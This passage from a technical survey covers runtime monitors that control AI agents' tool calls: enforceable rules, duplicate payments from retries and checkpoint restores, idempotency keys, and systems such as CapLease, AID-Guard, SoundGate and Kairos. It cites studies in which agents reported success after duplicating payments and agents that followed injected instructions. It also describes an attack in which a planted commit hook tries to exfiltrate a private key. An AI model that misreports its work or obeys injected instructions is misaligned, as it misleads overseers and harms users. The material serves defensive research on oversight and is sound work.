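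Rules of this kind are safety properties. Let $P$ be the set of traces that a rule accepts. The rule is a safety property if every trace outside $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

$$\tau \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some finite beginning } \sigma \text{ of } \tau \text{ has no continuation in } P$$

A monitor can enforce budgets and "only after" rules by stopping the agent just before a call that would break them. Later calls can't repair such a violation. For example, once the agent has refunded order 41 too early, nothing it does afterward makes the trace acceptable.

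Some rules require a later action, such as "every charge is eventually followed by a receipt", or $\Box(\text{charge}(x) \Rightarrow \Diamond^+\,\text{receipt}(x))$, where $\Diamond^+$ means "at some later step". If the monitor refuses every charge because a receipt might not follow, the shop can't charge anyone. If it allows a charge, the trace contains a charge without a receipt, but the agent may still send one, so the rule isn't broken yet. Stopping the agent at that point would only ensure that the receipt never comes, so stopping doesn't help, however long the monitor has waited.

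Agent-C and VIGIL can detect the missing receipt after the customer has paid, but they don't send it. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the trace may end there, and if not, it marks the run as having ended in error. VIGIL checks for such unmet obligations when the run is over.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress single actions and insert their own, as well as stop a program. A monitor that refuses one call and lets the agent continue is suppressing an action. A monitor that can also insert actions could hold the charge back until the agent proposes the receipt, then send both. It could instead allow the charge and send the receipt itself if the agent finishes without sending it.

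Both approaches work in theory, where an action is just a symbol in a sequence. A real charge returns a transaction number, which the agent may need to write the receipt. If the monitor holds the charge, it has no number to give the agent, and an invented one would end up in the customer's email. Inserting the receipt avoids this problem, but the monitor then needs a template and the customer's address. The mail server may also be down, so the monitor can guarantee only that it will keep trying to send the receipt.

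Changing the rule is often easier. "No new charge while a receipt is outstanding" is a safety property, because the monitor can enforce it by refusing the second charge. This rule leaves at most one charge without a receipt, but it delays the customers who are next in line. A deadline, such as a receipt within ten minutes, is of limited help because it defines when the violation occurs, but the monitor cannot stop the ten minutes from passing.

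Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, build on this difference between actions a monitor can suppress or insert and those it can only observe. The shop's monitor controls the agent's calls but only observes the customer's messages, the warehouse's records and the clock. It can enforce "no refund after the customer withdraws the return" by blocking the refund, but it cannot enforce "no withdrawal after the refund", because it cannot block the customer's withdrawal.

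Rules about secrets can also fail because a single run does not contain enough information to judge them. *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of information flowing from one variable to another. Similarly, if an agent answers a stranger's question with "no", whether this reveals a secret depends on whether the agent would have answered "yes" had the secret been different, which would have happened in a run that never took place. Tether's secrecy labels avoid this problem by using a stricter test that needs only one run, which is whether a file might contain secret data.

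## Stopping the same action from happening twice

Budgets and ordering rules don't prevent one of the refund agent's failures, the second $90 payment for order 41 after the reply to the first one gets lost. That payment is a duplicate effect, a second execution of an action that should happen once.

### How repeats arise without an attacker

An agent cannot tell from a timeout what happened to its request. The agent should resend if the request got lost on the way, stop if the service carried it out but the reply got lost, and wait if the request is still in transit.

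Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents cope with such faults in LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services, over 25,930 runs with nine recent models. When a reply was lost, the most capable models, instructed to do everything exactly once, checked whether the action had already happened before retrying. They duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. But when the request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report would not alert anyone to the duplicate.

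In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents ask to repeat an action. They gave agents from three model families 282 risky actions with uncertain outcomes, and in 39.8% of 10,152 runs the agent proposed an equivalent call again. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. These rates count requests rather than completed effects, so they do not contradict the 0.5% in LIMBO. They indicate how many repeats a monitor may have to handle.

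The software around the model can also cause repeats, because some client programs automatically resend a failed request without telling the agent. In LIMBO, automatic resending cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

Crashes can also make an agent repeat an action. Many agent frameworks save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, and return to it after a failure. If the agent made a payment after the last checkpoint, the restored state doesn't include it, and the agent pays again. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) restored checkpoints in 1,735 runs of benchmark tasks across five frameworks. In 40 runs (2.3%), an external effect remained that the restored agent had no record of. They attribute the low rate to the tasks, few of which had lasting effects on external services. An agent that pays refunds all day would presumably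 have this problem more often.

### Why looking first is not enough

The obvious remedy is to check whether the action already happened before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts this check in a wrapper around the agent's tools. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper waits and then looks for the intended result. It reports success if the result exists and sends the call again if it doesn't. If the check is inconclusive, perhaps because the service is slow to show new records, the wrapper waits longer.

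Li proves that no such policy is safe if a request can arrive late. Suppose the refund request times out at noon. It may be lost for good, or it may be stuck in a queue and reach the service at 12:30. If it is lost, the agent must resend it at some point, say at 12:10, to complete the refund. Until 12:30, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases, so the agent also resends at 12:10 when the first request is only delayed. The customer then receives two payments, at 12:10 and 12:30.

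In general, let $T$ be the time within which the policy always completes the task when the original request is lost, and let $\lambda$ be the delay before a lookup shows a new record. The policy produces a duplicate whenever the original request arrives after a delay $\delta$ with

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

If the service guarantees that no request stays in transit longer than $\Delta$, the agent can wait for $\Delta + \lambda$ after the timeout and then check whether the action happened. Few services publish such a limit. In one LIMBO test, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Even an hour of waiting per run prevented fewer duplicates than idempotency keys did without waiting.

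*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) points out that if an agent can't tell whether a payment went through, and the right next step depends on the answer, a stronger model may guess better but cannot guarantee the right step. The service has to either show the agent whether the payment went through or make one next step safe in both cases.

### The idempotency key

An idempotency key makes the same next step safe in both states. It is an identifier that the client sends with a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and not execute it again:

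```
refund(41, 90, "C-204", key="r-7f3a")  -> pays, transaction 5501 (reply lost)
refund(41, 90, "C-204", key="r-7f3a")  -> transaction 5501, no new payment
```

The service stores the key with the result of the first request, and returns that result for any later request with the same key. LIMBO's billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe and returns an error if a known key arrives with different parameters. The agent can resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer. If the delayed original arrives afterwards, the service has already used its key and makes no second payment. Li proves that this policy produces exactly one effect in all the situations above, provided that the service executes each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats. A batch that stopped halfway must also resume where it left off.

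LIMBO's services originally accepted keys for only some actions. When Li made every state-changing tool accept them and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry.

A monitor can prevent both mistakes by attaching the keys itself. With such a monitor, 99% of runs had exactly the intended effects. The monitor has to attach a key to the first attempt at every action, because there is no way to predict which requests the network will deliver twice.

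Wang's experiments also support changing the interface. When replies were lost, tools that detected repeated calls lowered the rate of duplicate actions by an average of 56.9 percentage points across three 2026 models. The reduction was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### When the agent writes a new identifier

An idempotency key works only if the retry uses the same key as the original request. An ordinary program can save its key and send it again, but a language model that restarts from an earlier checkpoint rewrites the whole request and may produce a different key.

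*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that creates a random reference number, transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The framework restores the agent's state from before the transfer. The agent then creates a new reference number, so the bank finds no match and pays another $500. Both payments look legitimate in the bank's records. Turning off random sampling does not reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the model's output.

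They tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All 10 runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate transfer, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. Ten runs per condition with one model are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates. Someone who controls a service that the agent contacts after paying can also cause the crash deliberately, and Wu and colleagues used this method to produce a double payment in the LangGraph framework.

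Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of related problems from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks:

| Framework | Reports | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again when the agent resumes |
| OpenClaw | 6 | The agent processes a replayed incoming message again |
| CrewAI | 5 | The whole team of agents runs twice and resends emails |
| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after the user approves it |
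| Google ADK | 4 | Rewinding leaves outside changes in place |
| Cursor | 4 | Undo reverts the work of unrelated agents |
| AutoGen | 3 | The first step runs twice |
| OpenAI Agents | 3 | Repeated function calls |
| n8n | 3 | Retries charge customers again |
| LiveKit | 2 | Tools fire twice |
| OpenHands | 1 | Parallel agents repeat code commits |
| Vercel AI | 1 | Repeated tool calls |

The list shows that the problem is widespread, but not how often it occurs, and popular frameworks will attract more reports. Some entries describe a different problem, such as Cursor's undo removing too much. Zheng and colleagues found no framework among the 12 that enforces exactly one execution at the point where the agent calls its tools.

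Zheng and colleagues propose a proxy that records every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the recorded one. If only incidental fields such as the reference number differ, the proxy would return the recorded result without executing the call. If the recipient or amount differs, it would block the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be deceived.

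A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In tests, a service that checked only the approval's digital signature accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

### CapLease: counting uses of the approval

A list of used approvals does not prevent a repeated action if the agent can get a new approval for the same action. Xu and colleagues describe a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The software issues a single-use token, the agent uses it, and the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. The software has recorded only that the first token was used, so it issues a second one, and another $500 goes out even though the agent has followed the rule of using each token once.

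Their system, CapLease, therefore keeps its record by the authorised action instead of the token. It defines the action's identity as

$$\sigma = (P_u, h_c, h_a, R)$$

where $P_u$ is the user, $h_c$ and $h_a$ are fingerprints of the operation and its complete arguments, and $R$ is the resource it affects. CapLease combines $\sigma$ with $e_u$, an identifier for the user's confirmation, and $b$, the number of times the action may happen. The identity leaves out the agent and the session, so restarting the agent or passing the task to a helper does not create a new permission.

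Suppose the user has confirmed one refund on order 41, so $b = 1$. CapLease then works in three steps:

1. **Issue.** CapLease writes a record of the permission to a ledger that survives crashes. The ledger accepts only one record for each pair of $\sigma$ and $e_u$, so if the agent asks again, it gets the existing record back.
2. **Prepare.** Just before the call, CapLease changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" in one indivisible step. If two agents try this at once, only one succeeds. CapLease also computes the idempotency key from the record's own number, so the agent has no part in choosing it.
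3. **Commit.** The call goes out with the key. The service returns a receipt containing the same key, and CapLease checks it and marks the record as "committed".

If the system crashes after the second step, CapLease finds the "prepared" record when it restarts and sends the call again with the same key. The user can revoke the permission only before the record becomes "prepared", because after that the payment may already have gone out.

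In the experiment with 10,152 runs, agents made 4,036 repeated requests. A system that tracked only token identifiers issued a new token for every one of them. CapLease stopped all the repeats and let each legitimate first action through. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process in 12,000 test schedules, covering 12 points of failure, and found no duplicate effects as long as the service honoured the key. An ordinary server with the same records and steps, but without CapLease's signed permission documents, did equally well. The protection therefore comes from the durable record, which a developer could add to an existing monitor.

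The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and 95% of operations finished within 1.41 milliseconds. This delay is negligible compared with the seconds a language model may take to write a call.

CapLease depends on an earlier check to decide which calls need authorization, and that check relies on the tools' labels. When Xu and colleagues labeled state-changing tools as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security test cases (97%) ended in an unsafe execution. With correct labels, none did. Signing the labels prevents someone from altering them later. In a separate test, all 27 attempts to downgrade a risky tool failed when the labels were signed and succeeded when they weren't. But signing doesn't help if the developer wrote the wrong label.

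### Two genuine payments of $20

Any protection against repeats needs a test for whether two calls are the same action. Suppose a user owes Bob $20 for lunch and $20 for a taxi and asks the agent to pay both. The agent pays for lunch, the reply gets lost, and the agent retries with a slightly different note. It then pays for the taxi. A monitor could build its key from the payee and amount alone, or from every field of the call:

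| Payment to Bob | Correct verdict | Key from payee and amount | Key from all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20, "lunch" | allow | allow | allow |
| $20, "Friday's lunch" (retry) | refuse | refuse | allow |
| $20, "taxi" | allow | refuse | allow |

The coarse key blocks the taxi payment, which is a false denial. The fine key pays for lunch twice.

Adding the time to the key does not resolve this. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time bucket, so the same call gets a new key in each bucket. With one-hour buckets, a payment at 12:59 and its retry at 13:01 get different keys, and the duplicate goes through. Two genuine, identical payments at 12:10 and 12:40 share a key, and the second fails.

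Rules written for each tool help more. A rule for payments can ignore the capitalisation of a note, or treat two ways of writing an account number as equal. CapLease uses such rules to put every call into a standard form before it computes $\sigma$, and rejects calls that remain ambiguous. Xu and colleagues tested the rules on 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects, across 27 risky tools. The rules cut the share of equivalent pairs that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%. They never treated two calls with different effects as the same in this test, but zero errors in 324 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 1%, which could block many genuine payments at a busy company.

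Better rules cannot help if both payments carry the same note or no note, because the calls are then identical whether the user owes Bob $20 or $40. CapLease uses the confirmation to determine how many payments the user intends. One confirmation with $b = 1$ permits one payment, however often the agent requests it, while two such confirmations, or one with $b = 2$, permit two payments.

Protection against repeated actions depends partly on the confirmation screen. If the software asks the user again after a timeout, and the user clicks "yes" believing the first payment failed, the retry may arrive with a new confirmation. Xu and colleagues require the software to reuse the original confirmation identifier in this case, and their guarantee does not hold otherwise.

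Business records often identify an action better than the call's wording does. An invoice number distinguishes two $20 payments to the same supplier, and the shop can use the order number to prevent a second refund. But if a customer bought two $20 mugs on order 41 and returns them a week apart, the order number alone would also block the valid refund for the second mug, so the shop has to include the item in the identifier.

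### Why the monitor cannot guarantee exactly one effect

Suppose the monitor can recognise repeats perfectly, but the payment service does not accept idempotency keys. The monitor records a refund as "prepared", sends it and crashes. When it restarts, its record is the same whether or not the service paid. If it sends the refund again, the customer may receive two payments, and if it does not, the customer may receive none.

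Recording an action before performing it, rather than after, does not close this gap. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and made each one fail between the action and the record of its completion. When the action came first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the restored agent repeated the action. When the record came first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip an action it had never performed. These rates are high because the researchers placed every failure at the worst moment.

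CapLease has the same limit. Xu and colleagues ran a control in which the service ignored idempotency keys. When the effect occurred but the receipt did not arrive, the retry produced a duplicate, even though the ledger was correct. They express their guarantee as

$$N_{\text{effect}} \le N_{\text{admit}} \le N_{\text{issue}} \le b$$

where the terms count the effects that occurred, the uses that CapLease admitted and the uses it issued. CapLease can enforce the second and third inequalities by itself. The first holds only if the service recognises the key.

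Without the service's help, a monitor can either never resend a request, which ensures at most one effect, or resend until it gets an answer, which makes at least one effect likely but risks several. Agent libOS takes the first approach, counting an unanswered call against the budget and not repeating it. This is usually better for a payment, but for an urgent warning to an engineer, a second message does less harm than none. Never resending also fails to prevent duplicates if the network delivers a request twice. In LIMBO, Li gave a recovery program perfect information about which requests were still in transit, but with the original tools it achieved exactly-once results in only 87% of runs.

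A service can also avoid the problem by offering idempotent actions, such as "mark order 41 as refunded" instead of "pay $90". Or it can offer a refund tool that, in one indivisible step, checks for an earlier refund and pays only if it finds none.

### AID-Guard and the stuck payment

Sometimes an operator has to give up on a stuck payment and send a replacement, perhaps with a new key. The service may then process the two requests as separate payments. A lookup that shows "not paid" doesn't make the replacement safe, because the first request may still arrive.

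The monitor in *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) keeps the original payment's reservation while the payment's outcome is unknown. It allows a replacement only after the payment service confirms that the original had no effect and permanently blocks it from taking effect later. The researchers call this block a delivery fence. With Stripe, cancelling the original payment creates the fence, because Stripe afterwards rejects any attempt to complete that payment. AID-Guard then either releases the reservation or transfers it to exactly one replacement.

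For this to work, the service has to give each request a stable identity, offer a cancellation that rules out later delivery, report definitively whether the request took effect, and keep that information for as long as the monitor may need it. Tong and colleagues tested these conditions with Stripe and the email service Resend:

| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe: normal payments, retries, conflicting requests and similar cases | 210 | One payment object in every run that should create one |
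| Stripe: cancel a payment, then replace it | 30 | Stripe rejected the old payment and accepted one replacement |
| Stripe: cancel and complete a payment at the same moment | 30 | The cancellation won every time, with no charge |
| Stripe: crash after the cancellation, before AID-Guard records it | 10 | No replacement until a lookup confirmed the cancellation |
| Resend: cancel a scheduled email, then replace it | 10 | One delivered email in each run |

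All the payments were in Stripe's test mode, so no money moved. The results show that two commercial services can provide what AID-Guard needs, at least under these conditions. The tests did not cover every possible timing, and the cancellation won all 30 races, so they don't show what happens when the payment wins. The cancellation tests also exercised the services more than AID-Guard. In another experiment, on a service the researchers controlled, removing AID-Guard's single-use rule or its fence caused no additional effects, because the service's own protections caught the repeats.

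Those protections expire. Resend keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours, so if an agent crashes on Friday evening and resumes on Monday, a retry with the old key may send a second email. The monitor has to stop resending before the key expires. The cancellation test also relied on scheduled emails, since a sent email can't be cancelled.

AID-Guard was much slower than CapLease's ledger, although the figures are not directly comparable because they cover different amounts of work. A normal call took a median of 6.8 seconds from start to finish with AID-Guard and 2.9 seconds without it. Recovering from a lost reply took about 10 seconds. Tong and colleagues describe the prototype as unoptimised.

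AID-Guard also blocked a lot of legitimate work. On harmless AgentDojo tasks, the number completed fell from 41 of 48 to 20 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 42 to 25 with Qwen3 Max. Tong and colleagues had approved each task's calls in advance with exact arguments and allowed each call once. They examined 38 failures that occurred only with AID-Guard. In 33 of these, the agent chose a permitted tool but wrote its arguments differently from the approved version, and in only one did it try to reuse a spent permission. Most of the failures therefore came from matching arguments too strictly, which in this design blocks legitimate calls instead of letting duplicates through.

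If a service doesn't meet AID-Guard's conditions, an unanswered request still counts against the reservation, and AID-Guard allows neither a retry nor a replacement. Someone then has to find out from the service whether the payment went through.

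## Refusing, holding and cancelling a call

A monitor can release a call, refuse it, hold it for a later decision or ask a person to decide. Unless it releases the call at once, it has to send the agent a response in place of the tool's result.

| Verdict | What happens to the call | What the agent receives | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | It goes to the service | The service's result | Continue |
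| Refuse | It never reaches the service | A notice that nothing happened, with a reason | Correct the call, try another step or report to the user |
| Hold | It waits at the monitor | A stand-in result, and a notice if the monitor later refuses | Continue provisionally |
| Ask a person | It waits for the person's answer | A notice that the call is waiting, then the outcome | Work on anything that doesn't depend on the call |

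### After a refusal

Suppose the refund agent proposes `refund(41, 90, "C-204")` while the parcel is still in transit. If the monitor returns only an error, the agent may take it for a temporary fault and try again. A more useful reply is that no money moved and the refund can go ahead once the return arrives. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) describes a monitor, SoundGate, that returns each refusal as an ordinary tool result. The agent learns from the result that the action did not happen because it was a duplicate, someone rejected it, or someone cancelled the run. In tests with real agent frameworks, the runs continued as if the tool had done nothing, and none got stuck in a crash loop.

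The monitor's record has to distinguish a refused attempt from a completed refund. Otherwise, as Ferrando (2026) explains in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a refused attempt can cause the monitor to block later valid calls. Under the rule "the agent never requests a refund before the return arrives", one early request is a permanent violation, so a monitor that blocks after any violation will also refuse a valid refund once the return has arrived. That is reasonable if the operator wants to abort the task. If not, the monitor should check the current call against the effects that have actually occurred, as the automaton for returns did. Clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal is unsafe because it can erase the record of an approval or its withdrawal.

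Ferrando tested this approach on seven scripted sequences of actions. Together, two monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed all 28 safe ones, including those that followed a refusal. No language model chose the actions, so the test provides little evidence of how agents react to being refused.

Repeated attempts at a forbidden call can make an approval for another action expire, even if the monitor refuses them all. In Ferrando's test, an approval stayed valid for six steps and each refused attempt counted as a step, so an agent that retried a forbidden call six times would need a new approval for the action it was allowed to take. An operator can avoid this by measuring an approval's age in minutes rather than steps. The operator can also end a run after the monitor refuses the same call several times.

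A refusal can also reveal information, such as the existence of a protected file. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) therefore proposes recording refusals as events that may influence later calls.

### Holding a call on a staged copy

Sometimes the monitor doesn't yet have the evidence to judge a call. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a software project by following an online guide written by an attacker. One step is to install a commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work.

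Their monitor, Kairos, puts the hook in a staged copy of the project, which only the agent can access, and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. Kairos refuses that request and, based on this new evidence, discards the hook before it reaches the user's real project.

Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks the file changes and network requests that leave it. A fixed policy gives one of three verdicts:

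1. If an explicit rule forbids the effect, Kairos refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the effect, such as its recipient or command, come from a trusted source, and its data may go to that destination, Kairos releases it.
3. In all other cases, Kairos defers the decision to an "oracle", which can be a language model or a person.

The oracle receives the user's task, the deferred effects and the trace that led to them. It can release only what the policy deferred, so it cannot overturn a refusal.

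How Kairos holds an effect depends on what the effect acts on. File changes go into the staged copy. A request that changes something on a server waits at a network proxy, while the agent receives a stand-in result. If the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a web page, a stand-in won't work, so the oracle has to decide before Kairos sends the request. Payments are awkward to hold because the agent may need a transaction number that doesn't exist yet, as with the charge and its receipt.

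Later actions may depend on a held action, so Kairos groups them with it and settles the group as a whole. If the oracle approves, Kairos applies the staged changes and sends the waiting request. If the oracle refuses, Kairos discards both. Kairos must settle the group before anything based on a stand-in result leaves the virtual machine. The prototype can keep only one group open, so the oracle must decide on the first held effect before Kairos can hold a second.

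Even after the effects are discarded, the agent's context may still contain a stand-in result for a payment that never happened. Without a correction, the agent could tell the customer that the money is on its way. Kairos therefore sends the agent a notice that lists the withheld effects and tells it to continue with the rest of the task, which still stands. The agent may propose a withheld effect again only if the user's task explicitly requires it.

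### Why the order of release matters

Kairos guarantees that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before its release, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. Hempel and colleagues state these guarantees for the sequence of released effects, which can differ from the sequence the agent proposed because a held call may go out after calls proposed later. Outside services receive only the released calls, in the order they were released.

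The difference also matters for ordering rules. Suppose the shop allows no refund after a customer withdraws a return:

```
12:00  agent proposes refund(41, 90, "C-204")   held
12:10  customer withdraws the return
12:20  a manager approves the refund
```

The refund passes a check at 12:00, but if the monitor releases it at 12:20, the shop refunds a customer who is keeping the goods. This is another case of stale authorization, so the monitor has to apply its trace rules again just before release. A held refund also needs a reservation in the daily budget.

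Ferrando's proof that a monitor can prevent violations depends on the same condition, that the monitor handles effects one at a time and compares each with the effects actually completed. The proof also requires that mediation be complete, that the monitor refuse every unsafe effect, and that a refusal or failure keep the call from going out.

### What holding gains and costs

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without a monitor. They then made Kairos refuse everything that the policy had not cleared. The attack success rate stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks.

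This comparison removes both the holding and the oracle, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from holding. An oracle that decided on each call immediately might have saved much of the same work. The commit-hook example is also untested, because none of the benchmarks builds an attack from steps that each look legitimate. The case for waiting until later evidence exposes an attack therefore rests mostly on argument. The tests also used simulated tools, so they covered Kairos's decisions but not its virtual machine.

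The notice seems to help the agent finish the user's task. When AgentDojo included an attack, the agent completed 69.5% of users' tasks with Kairos and 59.8% without it. Hempel and colleagues explain that an agent that follows an injected instruction often abandons the user's task, and that the notice sends it back to that task.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, tasks kept 90% of their utility when they continued past one held effect, but only 62% when they continued past two or more. Later steps often needed something that Kairos was still holding. Calls to the oracle also increased token use by 17.7% on harmless runs and by 33.6% under attack.

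### Asking a person

When a monitor asks a person about a call, the answer must apply to the exact call that person considered. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) reports a failure to ensure this in a monitor that keeps a signed record of every decision. The monitor tied each approval to an attempt at a step but not to the contents of the proposal, so a person's approval of 100 counted for a different proposal of 1,000,000. The system passed its own audit because the audit checked each decision in isolation. Arslan fixed the fault and then found five ways around the fix.

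Binding the approval to the proposal doesn't ensure the proposal is accurate. Arslan tested Janus on a lending workflow with a fixed limit on loan amounts. In two stress tests that approved every application, Janus refused every loan whose declared amount was over the limit, but it paid out seven whose declared amount was lower than the applicant's text supported. A person who sees only the declared amount could make the same mistake.

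People also take time to answer, or don't answer at all. SoundGate holds only the action that needs approval, so the agent can still look things up and work on other parts of the task. The operator can add a timer that rejects a held action after a set period. In Khan's test, the rejection stood even when a valid approval arrived later. For a refund, the agent can then tell the customer it was refused instead of waiting indefinitely.

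### Pauses that do not stop everything

Agent frameworks have their own controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. Khan tested six open-source frameworks to see whether these controls stop every action. The tests used small programs without a language model, so that only the framework's behaviour affected the results.

The most serious failure concerns approval. A framework can run several branches of a task at once. When one branch pauses for approval, the others in the same step keep running, and one of them may make a payment before the person has answered. A rejection then comes too late. This happened in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action:

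| Framework | Another branch acts during the pause | An action repeats on resuming | An action lands after a cancel | An action completes after its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
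| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

The two LangGraph versions repeat actions because they restart an interrupted step from its beginning. In the five Python frameworks, actions took effect after a cancel when the tool was running on a separate thread that the framework did not stop. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test.

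Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval pause ran during the pause. None of the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path. The failure therefore comes from how the framework schedules a step, and a faster human response would not prevent it.

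It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Khan ran four models on three tasks chosen because they tend to trigger the problem, with the approval pause on one branch and the action on another. The action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from zero for a DeepSeek model to 44% for GPT-4o. On τ-bench tasks, which Khan did not write, models mostly made state-changing calls one at a time, although GPT-4o combined several in 9 of the 52 batches that contained such a call. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, but none describes an action that went ahead while an approval was pending.

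### SoundGate's four properties

SoundGate runs as a separate program outside the framework. A small wrapper around each tool asks it for permission and performs the action only after a release. The request includes an identifier for the run and an idempotency key for the action. SoundGate then applies these checks in order:

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
  if run in cancelled:            refuse as cancelled
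  if (run, key) in released:      refuse as duplicate
  if (run, key) in rejected:      refuse as rejected
  if needs_approval:              hold
  otherwise:                      add (run, key) to released
                                  release
```

These checks, together with the handling of decisions and cancellations, give SoundGate four properties:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
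- It keeps refusing a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again.
- It refuses a second execution when a framework replays a step.
- After a cancel, it drops the run's held actions and refuses any that arrive late.

A cancelled tool may continue computing, but SoundGate refuses any payment the tool then requests. SoundGate cannot recall a payment it has already released. All four properties depend on complete mediation.

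Khan used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to check the rules in a model that handles one request at a time. A model checker then explored every possible order of requests, decisions and cancellations for a few runs and keys. It found no violation, covering about 75 million states in the largest case. A further proof extended the result to any number of runs and keys.

These results concern a model of SoundGate, so Khan also tested whether the actual program behaves like the model. The two agreed on all 12 million randomly generated operations. Another tool, Loom, checked the program itself with two threads competing for access. This testing is strong, but it does not prove that the program always matches the model. The work also found faults in an early version, where resubmitting a held action with the approval requirement switched off released it immediately, and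 a later approval could release it again.

In 20 τ-bench retail conversations lasting 30 to 40 seconds each, SoundGate released all 20 state-changing calls and added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per call. The test approved every call automatically, so this delay excludes the time a person would need to approve one. In a separate test, writing each decision to disk before replying took a median of roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds.

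### When the monitor fails

If the monitor crashes, the surrounding system can either let calls through or block them. Engineers call these failing open and failing closed.

SoundGate fails closed. When Khan killed it during a session, the wrapper refused the next action. After a restart, SoundGate still recognised an action it had released before the crash and refused to repeat it. Kairos treats a failed or unreadable answer from its oracle as a refusal.

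Failing open is especially risky with trace rules because the damage can outlast the failure. Suppose the shop's monitor is down for ten minutes and the agent pays a customer $180 in two payments. If these payments are missing from the record when the monitor returns, it can allow another $250, bringing the day's total to $430. It may also allow a duplicate of either payment. The monitor has to recover the missing calls from the payment service's records before it resumes. Ferrando's system marks a monitor as out of step when it misses an event, which at least prevents it from silently relying on an incomplete record.

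Failing closed makes the shop depend on the monitor, because the agent can't issue refunds while the monitor is down. Running several copies of the monitor reduces this risk. In one demonstration, Khan killed the leading copy of three, and another took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused a repeated action. The formal verification did not cover the consensus software that coordinates the copies.

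For payments and deletions, a delay usually does less harm than an unchecked action, so the better default is to fail closed, blocking these calls when the monitor fails. Delaying an urgent safety warning can itself cause harm, and a monitor that can only stop calls cannot ensure that the warning is sent. The operator can give such warnings a separate route with fixed recipients, or let staff send them without the agent. Harmless lookups can continue during a failure if they can't leak private data.

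Failing closed does not help if a developer forgot to wrap a tool, because an unwrapped tool never contacts the monitor. Khan therefore also confined the tools' network traffic to SoundGate, much as Brooker confines an agent's traffic to its gateway. An unwrapped tool then gets a network error the first time it tries to reach an outside service, and the developer can find the omission.

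## Where the limits come from

The refund agent's limits, such as $250 a day and one refund per order, can come from a company's written policy, the user's request, or records of normal runs.

| Source | What it produces | Whom one has to trust | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written company policy | Fixed rules for every task | The policy's author and the model that translates it | A rule is stricter or weaker than its sentence |
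| The user's request | Rules for one task | The user and the model that writes the rules | The rules rest on wrong guesses about data the model has not read |
| Calls recorded in normal runs | Permitted sequences of calls | Whoever decides that the runs were normal | The monitor refuses legitimate work that is new |
| Amounts used in normal runs | Budgets | The same people, and whoever measures the amounts | The monitor refuses unusually large tasks |

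### Compiling a written policy

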